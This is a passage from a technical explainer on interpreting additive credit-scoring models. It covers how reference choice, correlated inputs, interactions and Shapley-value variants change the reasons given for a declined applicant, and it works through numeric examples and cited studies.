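Utilisation ranks ahead of file age for both the score and the probability because, whatever the other inputs are, switching utilisation lowers the log-odds more than switching file age, and so lowers the probability more. So with a single reference case, changing the scale from log-odds to probability can't reverse the order of the reasons. For the decision, two reasons can tie, as they do with a cutoff of 545, but their order can't reverse. These guarantees don't hold when the reference is a whole population. A few very large differences can dominate an average in log-odds but affect an average in probability much less, because probability flattens out near 0 and 1.

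Researchers disagree about which output to explain. Nair and colleagues prefer log-odds, since developers usually fit models on this scale and the models are simplest there. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) recommends explaining whatever output the lender uses, which for accepting or rejecting a loan is the decision. This answers the applicant's question, but the reasons then depend on the cutoff. When the lender raises it from 535 to 545, file age goes from a minor reason to a joint first, although neither the applicant nor the card has changed. The paper notes that Shapley values for a decision are discontinuous. It also finds that the choice between log-odds and probability matters little when predictions vary little, which makes sense because the curve linking the two is nearly straight over a short stretch. A lender who wants to avoid dividing a probability among the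 features can report the points and give the two probabilities, 88.1% and 73.1%, separately.

### How the reference changes the order of reasons

Even in log-odds, the order of the reasons depends on the comparison. Nair and colleagues write the contribution of input k to a refusal as the difference between two values of its shape function:

contribution of input k = f_k(declined applicant) − f_k(reference)

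For an additive model, this division involves no approximation or averaging. Lenders still have to choose the reference, and they commonly use values at or near the maximum. The applicant with 531 points is 49 points below the maximum for utilisation, 34 below for file age and at the maximum for late payments, so utilisation is the main reason.

Nair and colleagues think that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. Suppose the average applicant scores −10 for utilisation, because many people use most of their credit, and +10 for file age. Our applicant is then 16 points short on utilisation and 30 short on file age, which reverses the order of the two reasons. Both sets of shortfalls follow exactly from the card, but the first is measured from a perfect applicant and the second from an average one.

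A lender could also use the nearest case it would have approved as the reference, which shows the applicant the smallest sufficient improvement. With a cutoff of 545, moving either utilisation or file age to its middle range would be enough for approval. If the reference differs from the applicant in only one of these inputs, that input accounts for the whole shortfall and the other for none of it. Nair and colleagues add that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and that a reference that varies from one applicant to the next may be hard to justify to customers. They also suggest that, because people can change some inputs more easily than others, the reference might differ from the applicant only in the easier ones. On the worked card, this would favour utilisation, since an applicant can only wait for a credit file to age.

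*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* takes its references from real applicants whose scores fall within a band above the cutoff. One of its policies picks the applicants whom the model's decision trees most often sort into the same end groups as the declined applicant. The paper states that the rule for computing Shapley values doesn't determine which policy to use. Recalibrating the model can move people into or out of the band, which could change the reasons given for declining an applicant.

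Many Shapley calculations use the whole population as the reference. If they fill in missing inputs without regard to the known ones, each input to a linear model gets its coefficient times its distance from the mean, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows. The paper tested such points on data from LendingClub, a lending platform. It ranked each applicant's inputs by their points and set up to ten of them to the mean, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster than when the ranking used Shapley values that account for correlations. This result was almost certain in advance, because in a logistic regression these points equal the change in log-odds that the test measures.

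That other version doesn't always return a linear model's terms. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and equal variances, and all three equal 1. If the inputs are independent, the points are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the points become 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so a correlation close to 1 gives both inputs about 2.5. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) finds the same contrast for linear models with several outputs. A variable can also receive points without being in the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and body mass index got points because it correlates with those inputs. The exactness argument therefore covers the terms of an additive model, but not every attribution that software might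 compute for it.

### Correlated inputs and concurvity

Correlation causes a different problem when the model is fitted, because the data may not determine the model's terms. If two credit bureaus report the same figure for every borrower in the training data, so that x₁ = x₂, then the formulas 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ make identical predictions for those borrowers. The first gives all the points to one bureau's figure, the second divides them equally, and the third gives the second bureau's figure a weight with the wrong sign.

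These are still three different models. If one bureau later falls behind and reports x₂ = 0 while x₁ = 1, the scores are 2, 1 and 5. Each set of points is faithful to its own formula, but none of them shows which figure matters for repayment. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, write that even a purely additive model has no unique additive explanation when its components are correlated. That is true if the explanation has to be determined from the data alone. If the model is fixed and can be tested on any combination of inputs, the earlier proof applies and the terms are unique.

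In practice, the choice depends on the fitting method. A penalty on squared coefficients is 1 + 1 = 2 for x₁ + x₂ and 4 for 2x₁, so it favours the first. The lasso penalises absolute values, so both have a penalty of 2. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* examined the consequences with gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The lasso tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group, so a ranking by the model's own terms missed some of those 40. A ranking by Shapley values that spread credit over correlated genes found more of them. With the elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the lasso, the model itself spread the credit.

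GAMs have a more general form of the problem, which statisticians call concurvity. By the definition of Siems and colleagues, it exists when there are functions g₁ to g_d, not all zero, and a constant c₀ such that

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d) = 0

for every case in the data. One can add any multiple of these functions to the shape functions without changing a single prediction on the data, though every plot may look different. Inputs don't need a linear correlation for this to happen. Siems and colleagues let x₁ be a normally distributed number and x₂ its absolute value, which are uncorrelated, and made x₂ the target. A model can predict the target perfectly from x₂, from the absolute value of x₁, or from any weighted average of the two. When they trained a neural additive model, a GAM whose shape functions are small neural networks, the two fitted terms had a correlation of 0.92.

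Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = λ × average of |correlation between f_i(x_i) and f_j(x_j)| over all pairs of inputs

Terms that are all uncorrelated can't cancel each other out, so concurvity is impossible when the average is zero. In the example, the penalty reduced the correlation from 0.92 to −0.03. Siems and colleagues also trained models on California house prices, 60 times with the penalty and 60 times without, changing only the random starting values. Without the penalty, a district's population and number of households received large contributions that mostly cancelled out, but both contributions were small with it. The penalty also made the estimated importance of most inputs vary less between runs, while the term for median income, which correlates little with the other inputs, hardly changed.

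The penalty raised the typical error on test data by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. It also did not settle how to treat strongly correlated pairs of inputs. For longitude and latitude, and for bedrooms and households, the importances fell into two clusters, because training tended to favour one input in each pair, and which one depended on the starting values. When two inputs are identical, the penalised model uses one at random and drops the other. The penalty makes the plots easier to read, but a reader who sees only one run could think the dropped input is irrelevant.

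Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, support this objection with simulated data in which the target depends on x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ is the square of x₃ plus a little noise. A neural additive model with the three correct inputs had an average test error of 0.528. Replacing x₅ with x₃ raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models look reasonable, and accuracy gives little help in choosing between them.

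They also found that uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other. For a target of min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the inputs, stronger penalties reduced the correlation between the fitted terms, but a nonlinear dependence remained, and it was still hard to tell what either input contributed on its own. Since this target contains an interaction, part of the difficulty may come from fitting it with an additive model.

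Zhang and colleagues don't reject additive models. They think a single well-determined model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need it to behave predictably. For learning about the data, they recommend showing experts a collection of models that fit about equally well (the Rashomon set). An item in a credit file that matters in every such model is better evidence about borrowers than one that matters in a single scorecard.

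Correlation also affects additive explanations of other models. Tan and colleagues doubled the number of bicycle rentals in a dataset whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, trained a neural network on the altered data and fitted an additive explanation to the network. The curve for temperature showed the expected bump in this range. The curve for "feeling temperature" also showed one, although this input played no part in the alteration. Its correlation with temperature is 0.988. The second bump may well be true of the network, since the data barely distinguish the two inputs, but it would still mislead someone looking for the cause of the extra rentals.

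### Similar accuracy, different shapes

Fitting methods can disagree for reasons other than correlation. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) is the classic demonstration, using a range of algorithms and ten datasets. Four of the algorithms had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866. Two of these build shape functions from small decision trees, one uses smooth curves called splines, and one, the fused lasso, favours flat steps.

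The models were almost equally accurate, but their plots differed. On data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, the spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a version of the tree method that updates the most useful input at each step showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while the fused lasso showed no effect. Someone using these plots to check for racial bias could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method. Chang and colleagues warn that a method that relies on few inputs can hide an effect of race in other inputs that correlate with race. Such methods may also predict less well for small groups. On census data about incomes, the selective tree method had a 5% higher loss than the standard one overall, but a 19% higher loss for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

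Some disagreements concern sudden jumps. In intensive care data, the tree method and the fused lasso found a sharp fall in the risk of death at exactly 332 on a measure of blood oxygen. This number is the average that replaced missing values, and doctors tend not to take the measurement in healthier patients. The spline smoothed over the drop and distorted the curve around it. The tree methods also showed dips in risk at blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds.

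A test in which the true shape functions were known makes the second finding less certain. Chang and colleagues kept the real inputs but generated new outcomes from GAMs they had fitted. Each algorithm did best on shapes like those it tends to produce. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the tree methods still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Some of the dips in the curves fitted to the real data could therefore come from the algorithm. Judged by their worst results across the generated datasets, the fused lasso and one of the tree methods recovered the true shapes best, followed by the other tree method and the spline. Plain logistic regression and the selective tree method did much worse.

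These results are consistent with the exactness argument, because every plot correctly described its own model, including the jumps that were absent from the ground truth. Rudin also limits "explanation" to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

### The cost of computing explanations

Reading the terms off a scorecard takes no computation, but answering questions about the decision does. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies how the computation time grows with the size of the model. A problem counts as efficiently solvable if the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. For the problems the paper proves hard, no known method always avoids exponential growth, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

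The points can show which inputs are enough to guarantee the decision, whatever values the others take. Suppose the cutoff on the worked card is 545. The best possible score is 614, and heavy utilisation lowers the best achievable score to 565, which still passes. Adding the short credit file lowers it to 531, so these two inputs together guarantee a refusal, while no single input does. To find the smallest such set, one sorts the inputs by how far their points fall below their maximum and takes them, largest gap first, until refusal is certain. The same list gives the smallest number of inputs that would have to change for an approval. Here one is enough, since the best utilisation range would raise the score to 580. The maximum is the right reference for both questions, even if an average is more informative about how the applicant compares with others.

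The method needs the highest and lowest values of each shape function. One can look these up when an input has only a few possible values, and calculate them for splines. For shape functions made of neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees), finding them over a wide or continuous range of input values is hard in the worst case, even though each function has only one input. The table summarises the results of Bassan and colleagues.

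| Inputs | Shape functions | Sufficient inputs, smallest change | Shapley values of the score | Shapley values of the decision | Whether an input ever affects the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few possible values | Any | Efficient | Efficient | Hard, except with coarse points | Hard |
| Many discrete values | Splines | Efficient | Efficient | Hard | Hard |
| Many discrete values | Neural networks, boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
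| Continuous | Splines | Efficient | Efficient | Hard | Efficient |
| Continuous | Neural networks, boosted trees | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The results for Shapley values assume independent inputs. Because the score is a sum, its Shapley values can be calculated separately for each input. This no longer works with a cutoff, because the effect of one input then depends on how close the others bring the total to the cutoff, as when the reasons for the applicant in the worked example changed between 535 and 545. A card with 20 inputs and five ranges for each has about 95 trillion combinations. If the points are small whole numbers, however, there are only a few hundred possible totals, and a program can count the combinations that reach each total by adding one input at a time. Rounding the points therefore makes the calculation easier, although it reduced the accuracy of some small risk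 scores.

As the last column shows, deciding whether an input can ever affect the decision is hard even for a card with short lists of values. An input with non-zero points can change the decision only if some combination of the other inputs brings the total close enough to the cutoff, so one has to determine whether such a combination exists. With splines and continuous inputs, it is enough to check whether the shape function is zero everywhere.

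Additivity makes the largest difference when inputs have few possible values. In that case, finding sufficient inputs, finding the smallest change and computing Shapley values of the score can all be done efficiently for additive models but are hard for ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles. For continuous inputs, an additive model made of neural networks has a proven advantage only in finding the smallest sufficient set. These are worst-case results, so a particular model may be much easier to analyse. Developers can also make analysis easier by dividing continuous inputs into ranges, as scorecard builders already do.

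## What a sum of single-input terms cannot represent

A scorecard can't represent a model in which heavy credit use matters only for borrowers with short credit files. Suppose heavy use lowers the log-odds by 0.9 for these borrowers, and a short file on its own lowers them by 0.7. If the log-odds start at 2.0, they stay there for anyone with a long file, fall to 1.3 for a short file with light use, and fall to 0.4 for a short file with heavy use.

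### A test for interaction

Write each input as 1 or 0, with 1 standing for heavy use and for a short file. The two inputs interact if

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) ≠ 0

The left side is the effect of heavy use on a short file minus its effect on a long file. For these borrowers it is 0.4 − 2.0 − 1.3 + 2.0 = −0.9. For a GAM, each term is added as often as it is subtracted, so the result is zero. Whether the test finds an interaction depends on which output is tested. The scorecard in the worked example has no interaction in log-odds but has one in probability.

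The same number limits how accurate an additive approximation can be. Any additive approximation contributes zero to the test, so its errors on the four groups must account for the whole −0.9, and at least one error must be 0.225 or larger in absolute value. However the developer fits the approximation, at least one group of borrowers will have a score that is wrong by at least 6.5 points on the worked card's scale.

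*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) defines the inputs in a larger set as interacting if the function is not a sum of parts that each leave out at least one of them. When the function has more than two inputs, the result of the four-value test for a pair can depend on the values of the others, and trying every combination soon takes too long. Tsang and colleagues therefore test each pair twice, once with the other inputs at their values in the explained case and once with them at their reference values. This can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other inputs have their values from the case and some have their reference values.

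### Main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) splits any function into a constant, a main effect for each input, and an interaction for each pair, triple and larger set:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁…d(x)

A function of ten inputs has 1,024 components, one for each subset of the inputs. Without further conditions they are arbitrary, because adding a term to a main effect and subtracting it from an interaction leaves the function unchanged. The components also can't be read off a formula. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives the example x₁ × x₂ with both inputs positive. The formula contains only a product, yet raising x₁ always raises the output, so x₁ should have a main effect.

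When the inputs are independent, averages determine each component. The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect of x₁ is the average output among cases with a given value of x₁, minus f₀. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ is the average output among cases with given values of both inputs, minus f₀ and the two main effects. Higher-order interactions follow the same pattern. The components are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the function.

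Suppose inputs A and B are each present with probability 1/2, independently, and let f be 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The average of f is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 when A is present and falls to 0 when A is absent, so A's main effect is +0.25 when present and −0.25 when absent, and B's is the same. The best additive fit therefore predicts 0.75 for both inputs, 0.25 for either input alone and −0.25 for neither, while the true values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each main effect has a variance of 1/16 and f has a variance of 3/16, so the fit explains two thirds of the variance. Every prediction is off by 0.25, which is the smallest worst-case error an additive fit can have when the four-value test gives 1.

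If f is instead 1 when exactly one coin is present, the average is 0.5 whether A is present or not. Neither coin has a main effect, so the best additive fit predicts 0.5 for every input and explains none of the variance. The same holds for any number of coins. With twenty, a function that is 1 when an odd number are present varies only through the twenty-way interaction, because knowing whether nineteen of them are present still leaves odd and even equally likely.

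In real data too, an input may matter only in combination with others. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that, in a model of bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted with other inputs. A plausible reason is that commuters and weekend riders use the bicycles at different hours.

The split also depends on how common each value is. An additive fit to "both present" explains 95% of the variance if each coin is independently present 90% of the time, but only 18% if each is present 10% of the time. In both cases the function is the same and the four-value test gives 1.

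### When the inputs nearly always agree

Now suppose the coins are still fair but agree 98% of the time. The best additive fit to "both present" changes as follows.

| A | B | Truth | Fit, independent coins | Fit, coins that agree 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

If the coins disagree with probability ε, the fit explains 1/(1+ε) of the variance, or 98% here. It looks almost perfect because the coins rarely disagree, but when they do, its error is 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the fit to independent coins. High fidelity on typical data therefore doesn't show that a model has no interactions.

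For "exactly one present", the best additive fit to the same coins is a constant 0.02. It is within 0.02 of the truth 98% of the time but explains none of the variance, so it would look faithful to an evaluator who counts close predictions but not to one who measures explained variance.

Dependence between inputs also changes what the components mean. The usual generalisation requires an interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its inputs, but it lets main effects correlate. For the agreeing coins, each main effect has a variance of 0.0625 and their sum has a variance of 0.245, because the two are positively correlated. If the coins always agreed, the decomposition would not be unique, for the same reason as with the two identical credit bureau figures. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) shows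 that the components are unique when each input has a limited list of values and every combination of values can occur.

A decomposition can also ignore the dependence between inputs, as one version of the Shapley values does. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) calls this the marginal decomposition. For the agreeing coins, its constant and main effects add up to 0.51 when both coins are present, 0.01 when one is, and −0.49 when neither is. These sums are nearly right in the rare cases, where only one coin is present, and off by about 0.5 in the common ones, which is the reverse of the best fit.

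Comparing how well inputs predict separately and together doesn't isolate interactions either. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) shows that predictive power mixes the effects of interactions between inputs with those of dependencies between them. With independent coins, each coin alone explains a third of the variance of "both present", and the pair explains all of it, which exceeds the sum by a third of the variance. With the agreeing coins, each alone explains 96%, so the pair explains far less than the sum, even though the interaction remains.

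### Interaction strength

The share of variance that main effects leave unexplained can serve as a measure of how far a model is from additive. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, define interaction strength this way:

interaction strength = Σ (f(x) − main-effects model(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average prediction)²

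The sums run over the data, and the formula equals 1 − R². Eshbaugh's linearity score is similar but allows only straight lines. Molnar and colleagues estimate each main effect by measuring how much the prediction changes when the input moves by a small step, averaging this change over cases with nearby values, and adding up the averages. The result isn't the best least-squares fit, so the measure can exceed the share of variance that the best additive fit leaves unexplained. For the independent coins, that share is one third for "both present" and 1 for "exactly one present".

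On four datasets, every additive model had an interaction strength of zero, as it should. The table gives the interaction strength of random forests, which average many decision trees, and compares their squared error with that of a boosted GAM.

| Data | Interaction strength of the forest | Forest's error relative to the GAM's |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.06 | 11% lower |
| Boston house prices | 0.10 | 25% lower |
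| Superconductors | 0.25 | 54% lower |
| Abalone | 0.30 | 13% lower |

Strong interactions in a model don't always reflect the data. On the abalone data, a support vector machine (another flexible method) was as accurate as the forest, but its interaction strength was only 0.12. Someone who wants to explain predictions by points could choose the support vector machine without losing accuracy.

Limiting interactions sometimes makes a model less accurate. Molnar and colleagues also searched for models that predict the quality of white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. The most accurate one had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64, so most of the variation in its predictions lay outside the main effects. The best model with an interaction strength of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52, and one without interactions had an error of 0.58.

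The measure combines interactions between pairs and among larger sets into one number, so it doesn't distinguish them. It is also an average over the data, so it would be low for "both present" if the coins nearly always agreed.

### Products of many inputs

You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, ask how well any list of points can predict the effects of removing inputs. In their setting, all d inputs are 1 in the explained case and 0 in the reference. The deletion error for a set S is the gap between the actual and the predicted drop in score:

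deletion error = |f(case) − f(case without S) − sum of the points in S|

The total error is the sum of this over all 2^d sets of inputs. For a product of all the inputs (a monomial), removing any input lowers the score from 1 to 0, so zero error would require the points in each non-empty set to add up to 1. As with A × B, this is impossible even for two inputs, where the smallest possible total error is 1.

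Choosing the points with the smallest total error is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a companion problem called its dual. Any valid solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the total error. You et al. used this to prove a lower bound for any given number of inputs. They calculated the bound for 2 to 20 inputs, found that it rose by a factor of about 1.94 with each extra input, and conjectured that it grows exponentially.

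A short calculation settles the conjecture for the product. The inputs are interchangeable, so no unequal assignment of points can beat the best equal one. When the number of inputs, d, is even, giving each input 2/d points minimizes the total error. That minimum is one less than the number of ways to choose half the inputs, which is 1, 5, 251 and 184,755 for 2, 4, 10 and 20 inputs. These points add up to 2, although the score falls by only 1. Complete points, which are 1/d each and add up to 1, have a total error of 511 with ten inputs, about twice the minimum.

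Insertion error tests the points in the other direction, by starting from the reference and switching sets of inputs on. For a product, You et al. prove that an explanation giving every input zero points has a total error of at most 1, because the score stays at 0 until the last input is on. The error is low even though the explanation gives the reader no information.

The paper's harder case is a binomial, the sum of two overlapping products. The smallest example is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, and the best points for its three inputs are 0, 1 and 0. These points predict that x₂ alone adds 1, when it adds nothing, and that all three inputs together add 1, when they add 2. The paper again proves a bound for each number of inputs and, from calculated values, conjectures exponential growth, this time by a factor of about 1.22 per input.

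The total error can grow with the number of inputs while the average error per set doesn't, because each extra input doubles the number of sets. For the product, the smallest average error per set is 0.25 with ten inputs and 0.18 with twenty. For the binomial with 18 inputs, giving every input zero points produces a total error of 128 over 262,144 sets, because few sets contain a complete product. You et al. prove that no list of points can predict the effect of every deletion from a product, or of every insertion into their binomial. This is narrower than their conclusion that models built from single inputs can't handle high-dimensional data. The paper describes the multiplied inputs as correlated, but the proofs involve only interactions, not a data distribution.

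### Why transformers have trouble adding

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are incompatible with additive explanations. Transformers read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an additive model, each token has a weight, and the log-odds are a constant plus the sum of the weights. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, each repetition adds 1.5 to the log-odds.

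A transformer combines tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average of vectors computed from them, with weights that add up to 1. If the text is "perfect" repeated any number of times, all the vectors are identical, so their average is that same vector. The rest of the network receives the same input for one copy as for ten and must give the same output, whereas the additive model's output rises with each copy. Further layers don't help, because each one again averages identical vectors. The only additive functions this argument doesn't rule out are those that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

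The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which practical transformers use to track where each token stands, and requires exact equality on every sequence up to the maximum length. With positional embeddings, a network could in principle work out the length and undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues reply that it would have to do so for an enormous number of possible sequences, which they consider unrealistic for networks of reasonable size. The proof also relies on sequences of one repeated token. BERT, a widely used text model, normally puts a special marker at the start of every input, so the average does shift as copies of the token are added. This case needs the same practical argument.

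Their experiments used unmodified models. They generated sequences of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, with labels that followed an additive rule, and trained BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller version of BERT on them. The transformers gave almost constant outputs when tested on repetitions of "perfect", and adding layers made no difference. An ordinary fully connected network learned the rule reasonably well. These test sequences are very unlike the training data, so the result is weak evidence about typical text. But additive surrogates also failed to match the outputs of the trained BERT and GPT-2 models.

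Leemann and colleagues propose a different surrogate, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM. It gives each token t two numbers, a value v(t) and an importance s(t), and averages the values:

log-odds = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

Suppose "perfect" has a value of 2 and "the" a value of 0.5, and exp(s) is 9 for "perfect" and 1 for "the". Alone, "the" gives log-odds of 0.5. Next to "perfect", it gets a tenth of the weight, and the log-odds are 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85, slightly less than for "perfect" alone. The effect of a token therefore depends on its neighbours, which a single number per token can't express. SLALOM can't represent a model whose log-odds are a sum of token effects, although a transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly.

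To measure fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real texts and compared the predicted and actual changes in output. One version of SLALOM had a squared error 70% lower than the best competitor's, while LIME, SHAP and the other competitors had similar errors. This version fits its scores to random deletions from the text it explains, so the test suits it. When the task was only to rank tokens by importance, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP.

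### Models that are nearly additive in practice

A model may contain interactions and still be nearly additive on the inputs that actually occur, so an additive explanation can be approximately right without matching the model exactly. The transformer result does not rule this out, particularly when inputs have a fixed length. If every text has 15 tokens and attention weights them equally, the average is the sum divided by 15, so the network can represent an additive rule. Credit applications with a fixed number of entries could be such a case. However, explanation methods that delete tokens change the length, and the average is then no longer the same multiple of the sum.

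Some evidence suggests that high-order interactions are often small. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, found that main effects and pair interactions together often captured most of the variance in a model's output, across several datasets and types of model. This supports additive models with pair terms more than it supports plain scorecards, which lack them.

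Even when a model is nearly additive on average, an additive explanation can be wrong about a single change. A rejected applicant who asks what would happen if one entry were different may be asking about a combination that rarely occurs in the data. With the agreeing coins, the additive fit explains 98% of the variance of "both present", but it predicts that removing one coin lowers the score by 0.5, when the true drop is 1. A lender can check for this by scoring the four combinations of the applicant's and the reference's values for a pair of inputs, with the other inputs unchanged.

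## How Shapley values divide an interaction among inputs

Those four scores are also enough to calculate Shapley values for two inputs. In the earlier example, heavy credit use matters only for borrowers with a short credit file. The reference customer has light use and a long file, with log-odds of 2.0. The applicant has heavy use and a short file, with log-odds of 0.4. Shapley values divide the difference of −1.6 between the two inputs.

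One can switch the two inputs from the customer's values to the applicant's in either order. If utilisation changes first, the log-odds stay the same, and the short file then lowers them by 1.6. If the file changes first, it lowers the log-odds by 0.7, and high utilisation then lowers them by another 0.9. Each input's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders.

| Order | Utilisation | Age of file | Total |
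|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Age of file first | −0.9 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.45 | −1.15 | −1.6 |

Shapley values give each input the effect it has on its own, 0 for utilisation and −0.7 for the file, plus half of the −0.9 interaction. Utilisation therefore gets −0.45. Heavy use lowers the model's output by 0.9 for a borrower with a short file and doesn't change it for one with a long file, so −0.45 is not its effect on any borrower.

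### The general formula and its axioms

With d inputs there are d! orders. In many of them the same inputs change before input i does, so one can group the orders by that set of earlier inputs, S:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the value function v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others are absent. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set with one input, and 1/3 when S contains both other inputs.

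The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, list four properties, or axioms, that together allow no other division:

- Efficiency: the points add up to the score with all inputs present minus the score with none. This is completeness.
- Dummy: an input that never changes v, whatever else is present, gets zero points.
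- Symmetry: two inputs that always change v by the same amount get the same points.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two value functions, its points are the sums of their points.

The proof shows why the Shapley value divides interactions equally. Any value function can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of products, one for each nonempty set of inputs. For a product such as A × B, the dummy axiom gives nothing to the other inputs, symmetry gives A and B equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole, so each gets half. By linearity, an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares from all the products.

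### What replaces an absent input

Most models need a value for every input, so someone has to decide what the score is when an input is absent. There are three common choices:

- A fixed reference: absent inputs take their values from one chosen case.
- Independent draws: absent inputs take values from randomly chosen cases in the data, without regard to the inputs that are present, and v is the average score.
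- Conditional draws: absent inputs take values only from cases that share the values of the inputs that are present.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defines SHAP values with conditional draws. It treats independent draws as an approximation, which is exact if the inputs are independent. Replacing the draws with a single average case is a further approximation, which is exact if the model is also linear.

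The coins that agree 98% of the time show how much the choice can matter. The model outputs 1 only when both coins are present. The case to explain is a rare one where A is present and B is absent, so the output is 0. The fixed reference has neither coin.

| Replacement | v(neither known) | v(A known) | v(B known) | v(both known) | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
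| Independent draws | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | −0.495 |
| Conditional draws | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | −0.735 |

A gets credit under conditional draws because its presence makes B almost certain, which raises the expected score from 0.49 to 0.98. It gets almost no credit under independent draws, because its presence then gives almost no information about B.

The choice of draw doesn't always change the points. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) argues against conditional draws using the example of a model that adds two fair coins that always agree. But both kinds of draw give each coin half a point when both are present and minus half a point when neither is.

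In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that such differences make the uniqueness result meaningless. The axioms determine how to divide v but not which value function to use, so each value function has its own unique points. They also object that some versions give points to inputs the model never uses. Suppose a model returns A, and both coins are present. Conditional draws give A 0.26 points and B 0.24. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because knowing B changes the expected score even though the model ignores B. They propose the version with a fixed reference, which they call Baseline Shapley, and prove a uniqueness result for it.

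The argument for conditional draws is that the alternatives test the model on unrealistic cases. Drawing the second coin without regard to the first produces a mismatched pair half the time, although such pairs make up only 2% of the data. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prefer conditional draws because they think the other two methods put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistics of its inputs. In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (2026), they blame much of the dispute on people confusing explanations that are true to the model with those that are true to the data.

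### Two models with the same points

Different models can get the same points even when the value function is fixed. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues compare x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The inputs are independent with a mean of zero in the data, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. Both models give this case a score of 3.

| Known inputs | v for x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | v for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ |
|---|---|---|
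| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

In the first model, x₁ adds 1 in every order, so it gets 1 point. Adding x₂ raises the score by 2 if x₃ is already present and by 0 otherwise. Since x₃ comes before x₂ in half of the orders, x₂ gets 1 point, and so does x₃ by the same reasoning. In the second model, every input always adds 1, so each input gets 1 point, as in the first model.

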